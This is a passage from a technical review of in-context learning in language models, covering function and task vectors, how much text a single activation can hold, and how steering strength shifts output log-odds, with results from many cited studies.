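Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which hides what each example contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed a function vector for each single prompt and took it apart. They blocked the last token's attention to all examples but one, extracted the vector that remained, and did this for each example in turn. They then fitted the full vector as a weighted sum:

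v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights depend only on an example's position and are the same for all prompts in a batch. Even so, the weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the full vector, and it kept most of the full vector's effect when added to prompts without examples.

Function-vector heads give more attention to examples that fit only one task. "Cut → cut" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "go → went" fits only the first. Wang and colleagues built prompts of ten examples, of which only three were unambiguous. In the intact model, those three received 61% of the heads' attention to the examples. When the researchers blocked information from passing between examples, the share fell to 32%, close to the 30% that an equal split would give. The heads' preference thus depends on earlier layers, which let the examples influence one another.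 These results come from simple word-level tasks, mostly in a model with 2 billion weights.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, had already argued that a task vector is a blend of the examples, and that the model treats the blend as if it were one representative example. This leads to a prediction about which tasks should fail. In their mathematical model, a simplified transformer that works on lists of numbers, a task is a matrix W that turns an input x into the answer y = Wx. From n examples, the transformer estimates W as a multiple of

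y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

The table yxᵀ contains the product of each entry of y with each entry of x. It has rank one, so it turns every input into a multiple of the list y. A sum of many such tables can represent a richer mapping, but a single blended example gives only one table.

A rank-one matrix W can't handle most tasks that require mapping x to y and y back to x, so that Wx = y and Wy = x. Every output of W is a multiple of one fixed vector, so x = cy for some number c. Then Wy = cy and Wx = c²y. Since Wx must equal y, c is 1 or −1, and y is either x or −x.

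Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with prompts such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the model must switch each letter's case. With ten examples in the prompt, it was right every time. Task vectors scored 91% on converting lowercase to uppercase and 99% on the reverse, but only 55% on the mixed task, where they usually produced the right letter in an unpredictable case. On mixed present and "-ing" forms they scored 41%, compared with 80% with examples in the prompt. The exceptions were copying (98%) and antonyms (73%), as the theory predicts if opposites behave roughly like negatives of each other. This fits Todd and colleagues' argument, since no fixed step can turn every x into −x.

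The proof doesn't carry over directly to real language models, because they are not linear. Some of the translation tests are also weak evidence, because the model did poorly even when it was shown the examples. On mixed English and French, for instance, it reached only 54%. Case switching is more convincing evidence, because the model clearly can do that task.

### Tasks that depend on the details of the input

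Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, tested both kinds of vector on newer models and harder tasks. They also derived what a fixed vector leaves out. A head's output is a weighted average over earlier tokens, so it splits exactly into two parts:

u = w u′ + b

Here u is the head's output with the examples present, u′ is what the head would produce if it ignored them, w is the share of its attention that stays on tokens outside the examples, and b is what it brings in from the examples. The examples therefore add b to the head's output and weaken its response to the query by multiplying that response by w. Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over many prompts for every head, layer and type of token, then applied these averages to prompts without examples. They call this edit a task operator. Because w multiplies the head's current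 output, the change depends on the input.

In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was as follows. The model scored zero on all four tasks without help.

| Task | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn into capitals | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Translate | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Remove duplicates | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| Reverse a sequence | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |

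The two Llama models in the study did worse with fixed vectors. Neither kind of vector scored above 7% on reversing or 3% on removing duplicates.

Part of the operator's advantage comes from editing more tokens. When Xiong and colleagues restricted it to the fixed words of the prompt template in the smaller Qwen3-4B, its accuracy on reversing fell from 39.1% to 7.8%. They also report that the additive part b alone scored 0% in this model on every translation, grammar and sequence task, and take this as evidence that the scaling w is essential. But an ordinary function vector, which is purely additive, scored 94.5% on capitals in the same model. The 0% scores may therefore be due more to how they fitted b than to a general limit of adding vectors.

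Vectors also work better for finding a negation word than for finding its scope, the part of the sentence it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not" and its scope is "call customer service often". Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted both kinds of vector for GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. They counted only sentences that the model got right with ten examples. With the vectors, GPT-J found the negation word with about 90% accuracy and Qwen with about 80%, while accuracy for the scope ranged from 0% to 50%.

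Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that long answers may be hard to trigger, or that the models don't learn to identify scope from examples. Length can't be the only reason, because the vectors had little effect in GPT-J even when the answer was only the last word of the scope. The second reason has more support, since GPT-J gave that last word correctly for only 24.5% of sentences even with ten examples in the prompt. Task vectors did better than function vectors on scope and kept working in later layers, perhaps because replacing an activation also removes what the model has already computed at that token.

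### A fixed direction or a change for each input?

If one direction is not enough for some tasks, the useful change may differ from input to input. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, computed a separate change for each input and set the criteria for success in advance. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to give the next, previous or mirror-image item in a set of 16 symbols, such as the numbers 0 to 15 or the letters a to p.

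Shan took the activation for "the number before 3" and subtracted the activation for "the number after 3". Shan then added this difference to a run in which the model had to name the letter after i. If the difference carried the operation, the answer should move from j towards h. Each number had its own difference and was paired with a letter five places further along, so the edit could not succeed by copying the position of the original answer.

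The edit shifted the log-odds between the two answers 55% as far as rewording the question would. Random vectors of the same length produced about 3% of the rewording shift, but differences taken from the wrong pair of operations produced 29%, so about half of the edit's effect was not specific to the operation. Shan had listed 36 combinations of wording, symbol set and operation beforehand. Only this one passed both the first round and the confirmation round, but Shan could not test most of the others because the model answered too few questions correctly.

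Shan didn't test the average of the 16 differences as a single vector, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the change has to depend on the input. A difference computed for 3 worked on the letter i, which suggests that at least part of it is common to different inputs, as a fixed task direction would be.

### Results across 36 models

Most of these experiments used a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, and on 11 tasks involving antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. The table shows the share of model–task combinations in which a vector reached a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples.

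| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

To find the "best settings", Da Silva and colleagues tried eight different head counts, eight strengths and every layer (2,048 combinations for a model with 32 layers) and kept the best score on 50 test words. This search favours function vectors, yet they still recovered less than half of the examples' accuracy in about a quarter of cases. Translation out of English was especially difficult.

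The assumption that a few heads carry the task also fails in some models. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Further training to follow instructions tended to help function vectors and harm task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures but found no feature that explained the differences.

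Some heads may work against others. Wang's *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that some candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models support the correct answer while others suppress it. Switching off the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The two groups' effects can nearly cancel out, so a small total effect may hide large opposing ones. The heads' roles also change with the task, which is a problem for a method that picks one set of heads for all tasks.

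Ordinary training also doesn't require a model to store a task in one place. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, such as predicting y from x under an unknown linear rule. Task vectors did appear, and using them gave a prediction error of 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing, but they worked less well than the examples. They appeared with only one of the prompt formats tested. A format with an arrow between input and output, like that of Hendel and colleagues, produced none. In deeper models the vectors became less distinct, possibly because the information spread over several layers. Yang and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewarded correct predictions from the vector alone. In these models, a single vector did about as well as a prompt with many examples.

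## How much information can one vector hold?

A vector can make a model translate into French without containing any French, because the model already knows the language. The vector only has to select that ability from the others. If there are eight equally likely tasks, selecting one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or three yes-or-no answers. The number of bits depends on how many tasks there are, regardless of how complex each one is. Choosing among 1,000 tasks takes about 10 bits, and among a million about 20.

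If the model has never seen a text, the vector has to specify it token by token. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so specifying a randomly chosen token takes log₂ 128,256, or about 17 bits. Ten such tokens take about 170 bits, far more than it takes to choose among a million tasks.

### Replacing an instruction with one activation

Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, tested whether a single vector can stand in for a written instruction. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a prompt such as "Given a country, return its capital" and took the activations h₁ to h_T of all T tokens at layer 12. They then combined these into one vector:

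v = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_T h_T

A small trained network reads each activation and computes its weight w. In a second run, Ardoin and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing only a meaningless placeholder character and an input such as "Italy", and they replaced the placeholder's activation at layer 2 with v. If v preserves the instruction, the model answers "Rome".

They trained the network on eight tasks, including capitals, currencies, antonyms and English-to-French translation, and tested it on new wordings and inputs. They also tested it on three tasks it had not seen in training: translating from French to English, giving the symbol of a chemical element, and adding small numbers.

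| Tasks | Placeholder only | One vector | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight known tasks | 34.03% | 85.35% | 86.92% |
| Three new tasks | 18.45% | 63.01% | 94.95% |

On the known tasks, the vector recovers 97% of the difference that the instruction makes. This requires only three bits of information, enough to identify one of the eight tasks, and often fewer because the input narrows the choice. For example, only four of the tasks take a country as input, so two bits are enough when the prompt contains "Italy".

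On the new tasks, the vector recovers 58% of the difference. The network can't have learned a separate signal for each of these tasks, so the activations must supply much of the information. Ardoin and colleagues also trained a more flexible network that could output any vector, and it scored only 43.89% on the new tasks, which supports this explanation. The new tasks still involve selecting abilities the model already had, such as adding and translating.

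The weights indicate which words in the instruction carry the information. Ardoin and colleagues had a language model reword the question "What is the industry this company operates in?" in 100 ways. In 85% of the versions, the word with the largest weight was "industry", "field" or "sector".

ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a stricter test than the eight tasks because the network has to convey questions it was not trained on, instead of the same eight meanings. Ardoin and colleagues put the question into the vector and left only the four options in the prompt. For a question about which object a magnet attracts, for example, the prompt listed only a wooden spoon, an iron nail, a plastic cup and a glass bottle. The model chose correctly on 93% of the training questions and 77% of the test questions, where guessing would give about 25%. With the more flexible network,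 accuracy fell from 87% in training to 48% on the test.

The network is never given the answer options, so the vector can't simply contain the right letter. But the vector doesn't need to hold the whole question. The idea of a magnet would be enough to pick the nail, and so would a guess at the answer that the model had already formed by layer 12. The 77% result therefore shows that the gist of a new question can pass through one vector, but not how much of the wording does.

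### A vector made by hand and a vector for nine tasks

Ardoin and colleagues also built a vector without training. They gave later tokens in the instruction "Give me the capital city of a country I name:" more weight, and added a large extra weight to "capital", "city" and the final colon. They scaled the result to a length of 100,000 and replaced a placeholder with it at layer 2. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which is not trained to follow instructions, then named the right capital 85.1% of the time. With only the three emphasised tokens, it did so 80.2% of the time.

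This vector has only 4,096 numbers, like any other activation in the model, but its norm (its length as a vector) is enormous. For comparison, typical activations in the Qwen model mentioned earlier had norms of about 50 to 430. Multiplying a vector by a fixed number adds no information about the task, but it does make the vector dominate its position, because whatever later layers add there is tiny by comparison. The method is also fragile. The 85.1% comes from the training set of countries, and the same construction reached only about 5.9% in the instruction-following version of the model.

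Ardoin and colleagues tested how many tasks fit into one vector by optimising v directly with gradient descent, without a source prompt. They trained a single vector for up to nine tasks at once and told the model which one to perform by writing, for example, "Task 4:" before the input. Accuracy didn't noticeably fall as they added tasks, even in Llama-3.2-1B.

Here the prompt selects the task, and the vector has to hold the list that links each number to a task. That list still takes only about 90 bits if each of its nine entries could be any of 1,000 tasks the model knows. The experiment therefore doesn't come close to the limit of what a vector can hold, and Ardoin and colleagues don't establish what that limit is.

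### What an optimised vector can hold

Finding the limit requires a text that the model can't already produce. Subramani, Suresh and Peters took this approach in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), before most of the work on steering. For each target sentence, they added a random vector to the internal state of a small version of GPT-2 and adjusted the vector's 768 numbers by gradient descent until the model wrote the sentence. With the vector added at a middle layer, GPT-2 reproduced sentences of up to 128 words almost perfectly.

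They also restricted the vector to fewer adjustable numbers and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share and is 100 for identical texts. The score was 100 with 768 numbers, 83 with 384 and 43 with 192. Scores fell most for long sentences, as one would expect if the vector could hold only a limited amount of information.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) took the idea much further in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They placed one trainable vector before the text, where the numbers for an ordinary first token would go. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector to make every token of the text as probable as possible, using the same kind of loss as in steering by gradient descent. Each text needs its own vector, and fitting one to a long text takes 10 to 20 minutes on a data-centre chip.

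A single vector of 4,096 numbers was enough for Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book, which is several pages. The result was the same for fan fiction published after the model's release, so the model wasn't just recalling books from its training. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

At 17 bits per token, 1,568 tokens amount to about 26,600 bits. The vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, enough in principle for about 3,860 arbitrary tokens. By this count, the book text fills 41% of the vector. But the count treats every token as a random draw from the vocabulary, and the tokens of a book are far more predictable. For example, a language model can predict "time" after "Once upon a" with almost no extra information.

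Kuratov and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the information gain, which subtracts what the model could have predicted on its own. If the model gives a token the probability p, that token costs −log₂ p bits. Suppose three tokens have the probabilities 1/2, 1/16 and 1/1,024 without the vector. They cost 1, 4 and 10 bits, or 15 in total. If the vector raises the second and third probabilities to 1/2 as well, the total falls to 3 bits and the gain is 12. The first token contributes nothing, because the vector didn't make it any more likely. Over a whole text,

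information gain = (bits needed without the vector) − (bits needed with it)

The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows. The second column of figures is the naive count of 17 bits per token.

| Text | Longest text reproduced | Naive count | Average information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 tokens | 26,600 bits | 4,866 bits |
| Recent fan fiction | 1,568 tokens | 26,600 bits | 4,769 bits |
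| Random words | 792 tokens | 13,400 bits | 4,541 bits |

A vector seems to hold twice as many tokens of prose as of random text, but its capacity in bits differs by only about 7% across the three kinds of text. It therefore behaves as if it has a fixed capacity of somewhat under 5,000 bits, and it holds more tokens of predictable text because each token takes fewer bits. The model reproduced a text correctly if encoding it without the vector took fewer bits than this. For longer texts, the vector reduced the number of bits needed by about the same fixed amount.

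The vector's usable capacity is about 7% of its 65,536 bits, or 1.2 bits for each 16-bit number. This is low partly because many different vectors produce the same text. Kuratov and colleagues fitted several vectors to one text from different random starting points, and the resulting vectors were far apart. A perfectly efficient code would use each of those vectors for a different text.

The number of tokens a model can reproduce grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors let Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168 tokens. One vector can replace 1,568 token vectors, but Kuratov and colleagues calculate that it takes up more disk space than the text itself. Standard compression programs shrink the same books to about half their size.

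### How exact is the reproduction?

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly when given the true preceding tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. Under this procedure, a mistake doesn't affect later predictions. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, so one early mistake can make the rest of the text wrong.

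Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues found in *Progressive Cramming* (2026) that this happens often. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.1% of the tokens right with teacher forcing, but in free generation only 0.4% of its output matched the text. The few errors fell mostly on the first two tokens. When the researchers trained the vectors until 99.96% of the tokens were right, the match in free generation rose to 40% on average, though it varied widely between texts.

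They then fitted the vector to one token and refitted it after adding each further token, until they could no longer get every token right. This gave an average of 1,438 tokens with teacher forcing. An appendix reports that only 68.5% of the output matched in free generation, although in most of the paper they treat success with teacher forcing as a guarantee of perfect free generation. At some positions, the scores of the right token and the runner-up were so close that tiny rounding differences between the two ways of running the model could reverse their order. When they required a clear lead for every token, free generation became perfect, but the length fell to 700 tokens. A modified search raised it to 843.

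So 1,568 tokens is too high for text that the model can write out unaided. This objection applies less to the information gain. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the true tokens before it, so adding up the tokens' negative log probabilities is a legitimate way to measure how much information the vector holds about the text. Tarasov and colleagues measured an average gain of 4,391 bits for their 1,438 tokens, close to the earlier result.

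They also found that surprising tokens generally took more optimisation steps to add than predictable ones in all four models they examined. One would expect this if the limit is on the number of bits a vector can hold.

*Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Tarasov et al., 2025) reports that a frozen model can produce hundreds of correct tokens in a single pass from two trained vectors, without seeing any earlier part of the text. The model therefore doesn't have the help of the true preceding tokens, each of which would narrow down the next.

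### What the model's weights supply

For text from a book, the vector supplies about 3 bits per token, whereas a random token would need 17. The model's weights supply the other 14 bits, because they contain knowledge of English that lets the model predict much of each token from the text so far. Subramani and colleagues had seen the same effect on a smaller scale, with vectors that recovered book sentences best, shuffled sentences less well and random tokens worst.

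The weights also determine how well the model can decode the vector. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both use input vectors of 2,048 numbers, yet Kuratov and colleagues measured an information gain of about 790 bits for Pythia and 2,120 for Llama. The gap is just as clear for random words, so Llama's better knowledge of English can't be the main reason.

This complicates one of Ardoin and colleagues' conclusions. Their method worked less well in smaller models, and they suggest that narrower activations may limit how much can be compressed. They give the width of Llama-3.2-1B as 1,024 numbers, while Kuratov and colleagues list 2,048. Smaller models also have fewer layers and less knowledge, and the comparison doesn't separate these differences from the effect of width.

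Tarasov and colleagues tested depth more directly by cutting models down to their first few layers and briefly retraining them. Llama-3.1-8B could recover 97 tokens from a vector with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four and 1,438 with all 32, although the vector's width stayed the same. SmolLM2-1.7B is an exception to their conclusion that capacity always rises with depth, since it recovered 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24. The comparison also counts tokens, and a model with fewer layers probably predicts English less well, so some of the increase may come from better prediction and the rest from better decoding.

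### Holding a text and being able to use it

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) defines a good memory as one from which the input can be accurately reconstructed. The optimised vectors are excellent memories by that standard, but a model that can reproduce a question from a vector can't necessarily answer it.

Tarasov and colleagues fitted vectors to ARC-Easy questions until SmolLM2-1.7B could reproduce each question perfectly from its vector with teacher forcing. The model answered 68.7% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained the original text, but only 30.9%, not far above guessing, when the vector replaced it. Putting the vector before the full question also lowered accuracy, from 63.5% to 43.3% in Llama-3.1-8B.

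On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in which the model had to write out its answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave no valid answers when a vector replaced both the worked examples and the question. A random vector did little damage, so the failure comes from what the optimisation put into the vector. Tests on another benchmark suggest that the problem arises in the early layers. When Tarasov and colleagues stopped the first several layers from attending to the vector, Llama's normal accuracy returned, but the model could no longer reproduce the text.

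Ardoin and colleagues got 77% on ARC-Easy from a single vector, but they used a larger model and a different way of scoring, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference in how the vectors were made probably matters. Their vector is a weighted sum of activations that the model computed while reading the question, with weights chosen to get the right answer. The vectors in *Progressive Cramming* were chosen only to make the model repeat the question. They may hold far more of the wording, but in a form that the rest of the model can't use.

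### What an ordinary activation does hold

The figure of nearly 5,000 bits applies to vectors that researchers fitted to a text over thousands of steps. An activation from an ordinary run may hold less, because training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, which often doesn't require a full record of the earlier ones.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different texts produce different last-token activations in transformer language models, so in principle that one activation identifies the whole text. But their method for recovering the exact text needs the activations of every token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also uses the activations of all positions together. The proof also assumes that activations are numbers with unlimited digits. A single activation stored in 65,536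 bits can't distinguish all texts of more than about 3,860 tokens, because there are more such texts than possible activations. Even for shorter texts, two activations may differ by too little to affect any later layer.

*Rep2Text* (2025) trains a decoder to reconstruct a Wikipedia passage from a single activation, taken from the passage's last token at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. Word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.60 for 8-token passages and 0.36 for 64-token passages. The decoder recovered the topic much better than the wording. These scores are an inexact measure of capacity, because a better decoder might recover more and some of the matching words are probably common ones the decoder could have guessed. Still, an optimised vector for the same model can specify well over a thousand tokens, while this decoder couldn't reliably recover even eight from an ordinary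 activation.

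## How does the change in output grow with steering strength?

Doubling the strength of a steering vector doubles the change to the activation but rarely doubles the change in behaviour. A behaviour that appears in 2% of replies might rise to 27% at one strength and 88% at twice that strength, while a much rarer behaviour hardly appears at either. Both results can follow from one rule, that the log-odds of a behaviour rise linearly with steering strength. This rule holds until the strength becomes too large.

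### Equal steps in log-odds

In the toy model with "party" and "wedding", each extra half unit of strength added 1.5 to the log-odds, because the logits depended linearly on the activation. More generally, suppose that a fixed list of numbers w gives the log-odds of a behaviour:

log-odds = w·h + constant

Adding αv to h turns this into

log-odds = w·h + constant + α(w·v)

The new term doesn't contain h, so the edit shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt. The probability does not move by a constant amount, because a log-odds value L corresponds to the probability

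p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

This curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat when the behaviour is very rare or almost certain, and steepest when its probability is 50%. In the following invented example, an edit adds 3 to the log-odds of each of four behaviours.

| Log-odds before | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.0045% | 0.09% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.9% |

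A shift of 3 in log-odds multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20. The rarest behaviour becomes about 20 times as likely, but a researcher who samples 100 replies will probably not see it and may conclude that the vector does nothing. Gains in percentage points are therefore a poor way to compare vectors for behaviours that start from different rates.

### Steering and examples in one formula

Examples in the prompt also make a behaviour more likely, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both effects with one equation. They treat the probability of answering in line with a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, as the model's "belief" in that concept. By Bayes' rule, the odds after some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by a factor for the evidence. In logarithms the multiplication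 becomes addition:

log-odds = aα + b + γN^s

Here b is the log-odds without steering or examples, a is the shift per unit of steering strength, and N is the number of examples. The constants γ and s set how much the examples contribute. Earlier work had found that later examples add less, so in the formula the nth example's contribution shrinks in proportion to n^(s−1), and the total grows as N^s. If s were 1, every example would add the same amount. With s = 0.5, four examples have twice the effect of one.

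The steering term is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the view that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If a linear formula can recover the concept from the activation, adding a multiple of the concept's direction shifts the log-odds by a constant, as in the derivation above. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior odds and the examples supply evidence.

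The formula also predicts the crossover N*, the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not. Setting the log-odds to zero gives γN^s = −(aα + b), so

N* = [−(aα + b)/γ]^(1/s)

With the invented values a = 1.5, b = −4, γ = 1 and s = 0.5, N* is 4² = 16 examples without steering. It falls to 2.5², or about 6, at strength 1 and to 1 at strength 2. Steering against the behaviour at strength −1 raises it to about 30. A prompt with four examples produces the behaviour 12% of the time without steering and 73% of the time at strength 2. Above a strength of about 2.7, the behaviour is more likely than not even without examples.

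Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five sets of 1,000 statements. Three sets describe the personality traits psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two describe the views that morality is an illusion and that life has no meaning. The model answered yes or no to whether it would say each statement, and "yes" fitted the persona for half of them. The prompts contained up to 128 answered examples. The researchers steered the model by adding a difference-of-means vector at the single layer where it worked best.

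They fitted the four constants to results at some strengths and predicted the results at the others. The table gives the correlation between predictions and measurements.

| Model | Behaviour | Crossover N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

For Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona, the correlation for behaviour was again 0.98. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models readily claim, such as an interest in science. It was 0.96 in a test with three possible answers, where the model had to learn from examples to label the sentiment of financial sentences with the wrong words.

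These are strong results for a formula with four constants, but the test is fairly easy. The researchers tried strengths in steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1, so many of the held-out strengths lay between two fitted ones. The correlation can also be high when the predicted values are inaccurate, as long as they rise and fall with the measured ones.

The formula describes averages over many prompts, and it fits those averages better than it fits the raw data. Averaging can hide the size of the effect on a single prompt. Suppose half of all prompts start at log-odds of −4 and half at 4, so that the behaviour appears 50% of the time overall. Adding 3 to the log-odds of every prompt raises the average to only 63%, the same change as adding about 0.5 to a prompt that starts at 50%. The fitted value of a therefore doesn't have to equal the shift on any one prompt. Apart from the sentiment task, all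 the tests involved a choice between two answers, which is much simpler than writing free text.

### New evidence after steering

If steering only changes the prior odds, later evidence should add to its effect without erasing it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that whether this holds depends on how long the steering vector is applied. Their models read a record of coin tosses and predicted the next toss. The vector was the average difference between the activations for records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads.

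A vector added at every token acts as the constant aα in the formula. Li and colleagues also tried adding the vector only at the last 4 or 16 positions of the record. This moved the prediction as a different record would have, but sixteen new tosses then removed most of the effect. At most 12% of it remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, whereas a real record kept 42–43% of its influence. A neutral passage of the same length about a library left the effect in place, so the tosses themselves must have undone it.

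Li and colleagues suggest that these models don't store how much evidence supports a prediction but work it out again from the text, and an added vector has no corresponding text. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, a vector added at 16 positions kept 40% of its effect, compared with 29% for a real record. Three quarters of that model's layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens, which might preserve the edit. But the model also belongs to a newer generation than the other two, so the difference may have another cause.

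### Where the straight line ends

The constant shift holds only within a limited range of strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues found that it held from about −3 to 3 for the three personality traits, and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic views. Beyond these ranges, the share of answers that fit the persona moved towards 50%, even with very long prompts. The rule may also fail for very small edits if the activation lies on a plateau, where such edits barely change the output.

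A proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggests why the share approaches 50%. Transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before passing it to an attention head or MLP. When αv is far longer than the original activation, the rescaled result is almost the same for every prompt. The proof shows that the output then approaches a fixed distribution that depends only on the steering vector. A model in this state would give the same answer to every statement. Since "yes" fits the persona for exactly half the statements, it would score 50%.

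Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured what happens between these extremes. For each prompt they took one answer that expresses a concept and one that expresses its opposite, and compared the two answers' probabilities at many strengths. The log-odds at first changed in a straight line, then bent, and finally levelled off. Xu and colleagues describe the whole curve by

log-odds = (aα + a₀) × D(α) + b

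where a₀ is the prompt's own contribution and b is a constant. The factor D(α) stays close to 1 for small strengths, which gives the straight line, and falls towards 0 as the strength grows. They interpret D as a penalty for leaving the region where activations normally lie, and link it to the loss of capability under strong steering.

The formula explained more than 95% of the variation in most tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. But it has nine adjustable constants (a, a₀, b and six in D, three for positive strengths and three for negative ones), which is enough to fit many smooth curves. The good fit supports the three-stage shape, but doesn't show that leaving a normal region causes it.

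### Why most tokens rise and then fall

Even when a concept as a whole becomes steadily more likely, most individual words don't. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive this from a very simple model in which each text has a single activation h and one matrix turns h directly into logits. They divide the vocabulary into separate groups, each standing for a concept, such as lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. They assume that a token is more likely after a text from its own group, and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

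In this model, steering with a difference of means multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

p(z at strength α) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

M(z) is the average log-probability of token z after the texts that show the concept, minus its average after the contrasting texts. It is positive for tokens that belong to the concept and zero or negative for all others. Differentiating the formula gives the rate at which a token's probability changes:

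dp/dα = p(z at strength α) × [M(z) − average M at strength α]

A token becomes more likely only while its M is above the average M, which weights each token by its current probability. As the strength grows, tokens with a high M take up more of the probability, so the average rises and passes the M of one token after another.

Here is an invented example with four possible next words and a vector for joy.

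| Strength | "ecstatic" (M = 3) | "happy" (M = 2) | "early" (M = 0) | "gloomy" (M = −1) | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% | −0.29 |
| 0.4 | 3.5% | 9.5% | 58.5% | 28.5% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 16.8% | 24.8% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.88 |
| 1.6 | 43.0% | 34.7% | 19.5% | 2.9% | 1.96 |
| 3 | 82.9% | 16.5% | 0.6% | 0.02% | 2.82 |

"Early" is unrelated to joy, but its probability rises at first because "gloomy" becomes less likely. It peaks near strength 0.4, where the average M reaches 0. "Happy" peaks near 1.6, where the average M reaches 2. Words outside the concept always peak before words inside it because their M is lower. Only the word with the highest M rises throughout, and only the word with the lowest M falls throughout.

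In this theory, the constant shift in log-odds still holds for pairs of words. The log-odds of "happy" against "early" grow by exactly 2 per unit of strength, however the other words change. The combined probability of the two joyful words again follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 5% to 42% at strength 1 and 99% at strength 3. The best strength for a reply is probably in the middle of this range, where words for the concept are common but no single word dominates.

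The theory also predicts that a small edit increases the model's average error in predicting ordinary text by α²/2 times the variance of M, so halving the strength cuts the increase to a quarter. It predicts harm from any edit partly because it assumes perfect training, which leaves the model no room to improve. But when Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested real models on a million tokens of web text, the error also rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction.

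The researchers tested eleven models: a one-layer model they trained themselves, three sizes of GPT-2, and versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral with up to 8 billion weights. The vectors covered twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. The rise and fall in the probability of single tokens appeared in all the models. But each plot followed only the eight tokens most likely at a strength of 200, so the plots don't show how the rest of the vocabulary behaves.

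The S-shaped curve held less consistently for whole concepts. The paper describes the pattern as "more often true than false", and it held least well when early layers were steered. In some cases, the model produced mostly punctuation over a range of strengths. In Gemma 3 1B, the score for "evil" rose early, dipped and rose again as steering strength increased. The language model that judged the replies had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and giving it stricter instructions removed most of the early rise. An irregular response curve can therefore come from the scoring as well as from the steered model.

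### The direction and length of an activation

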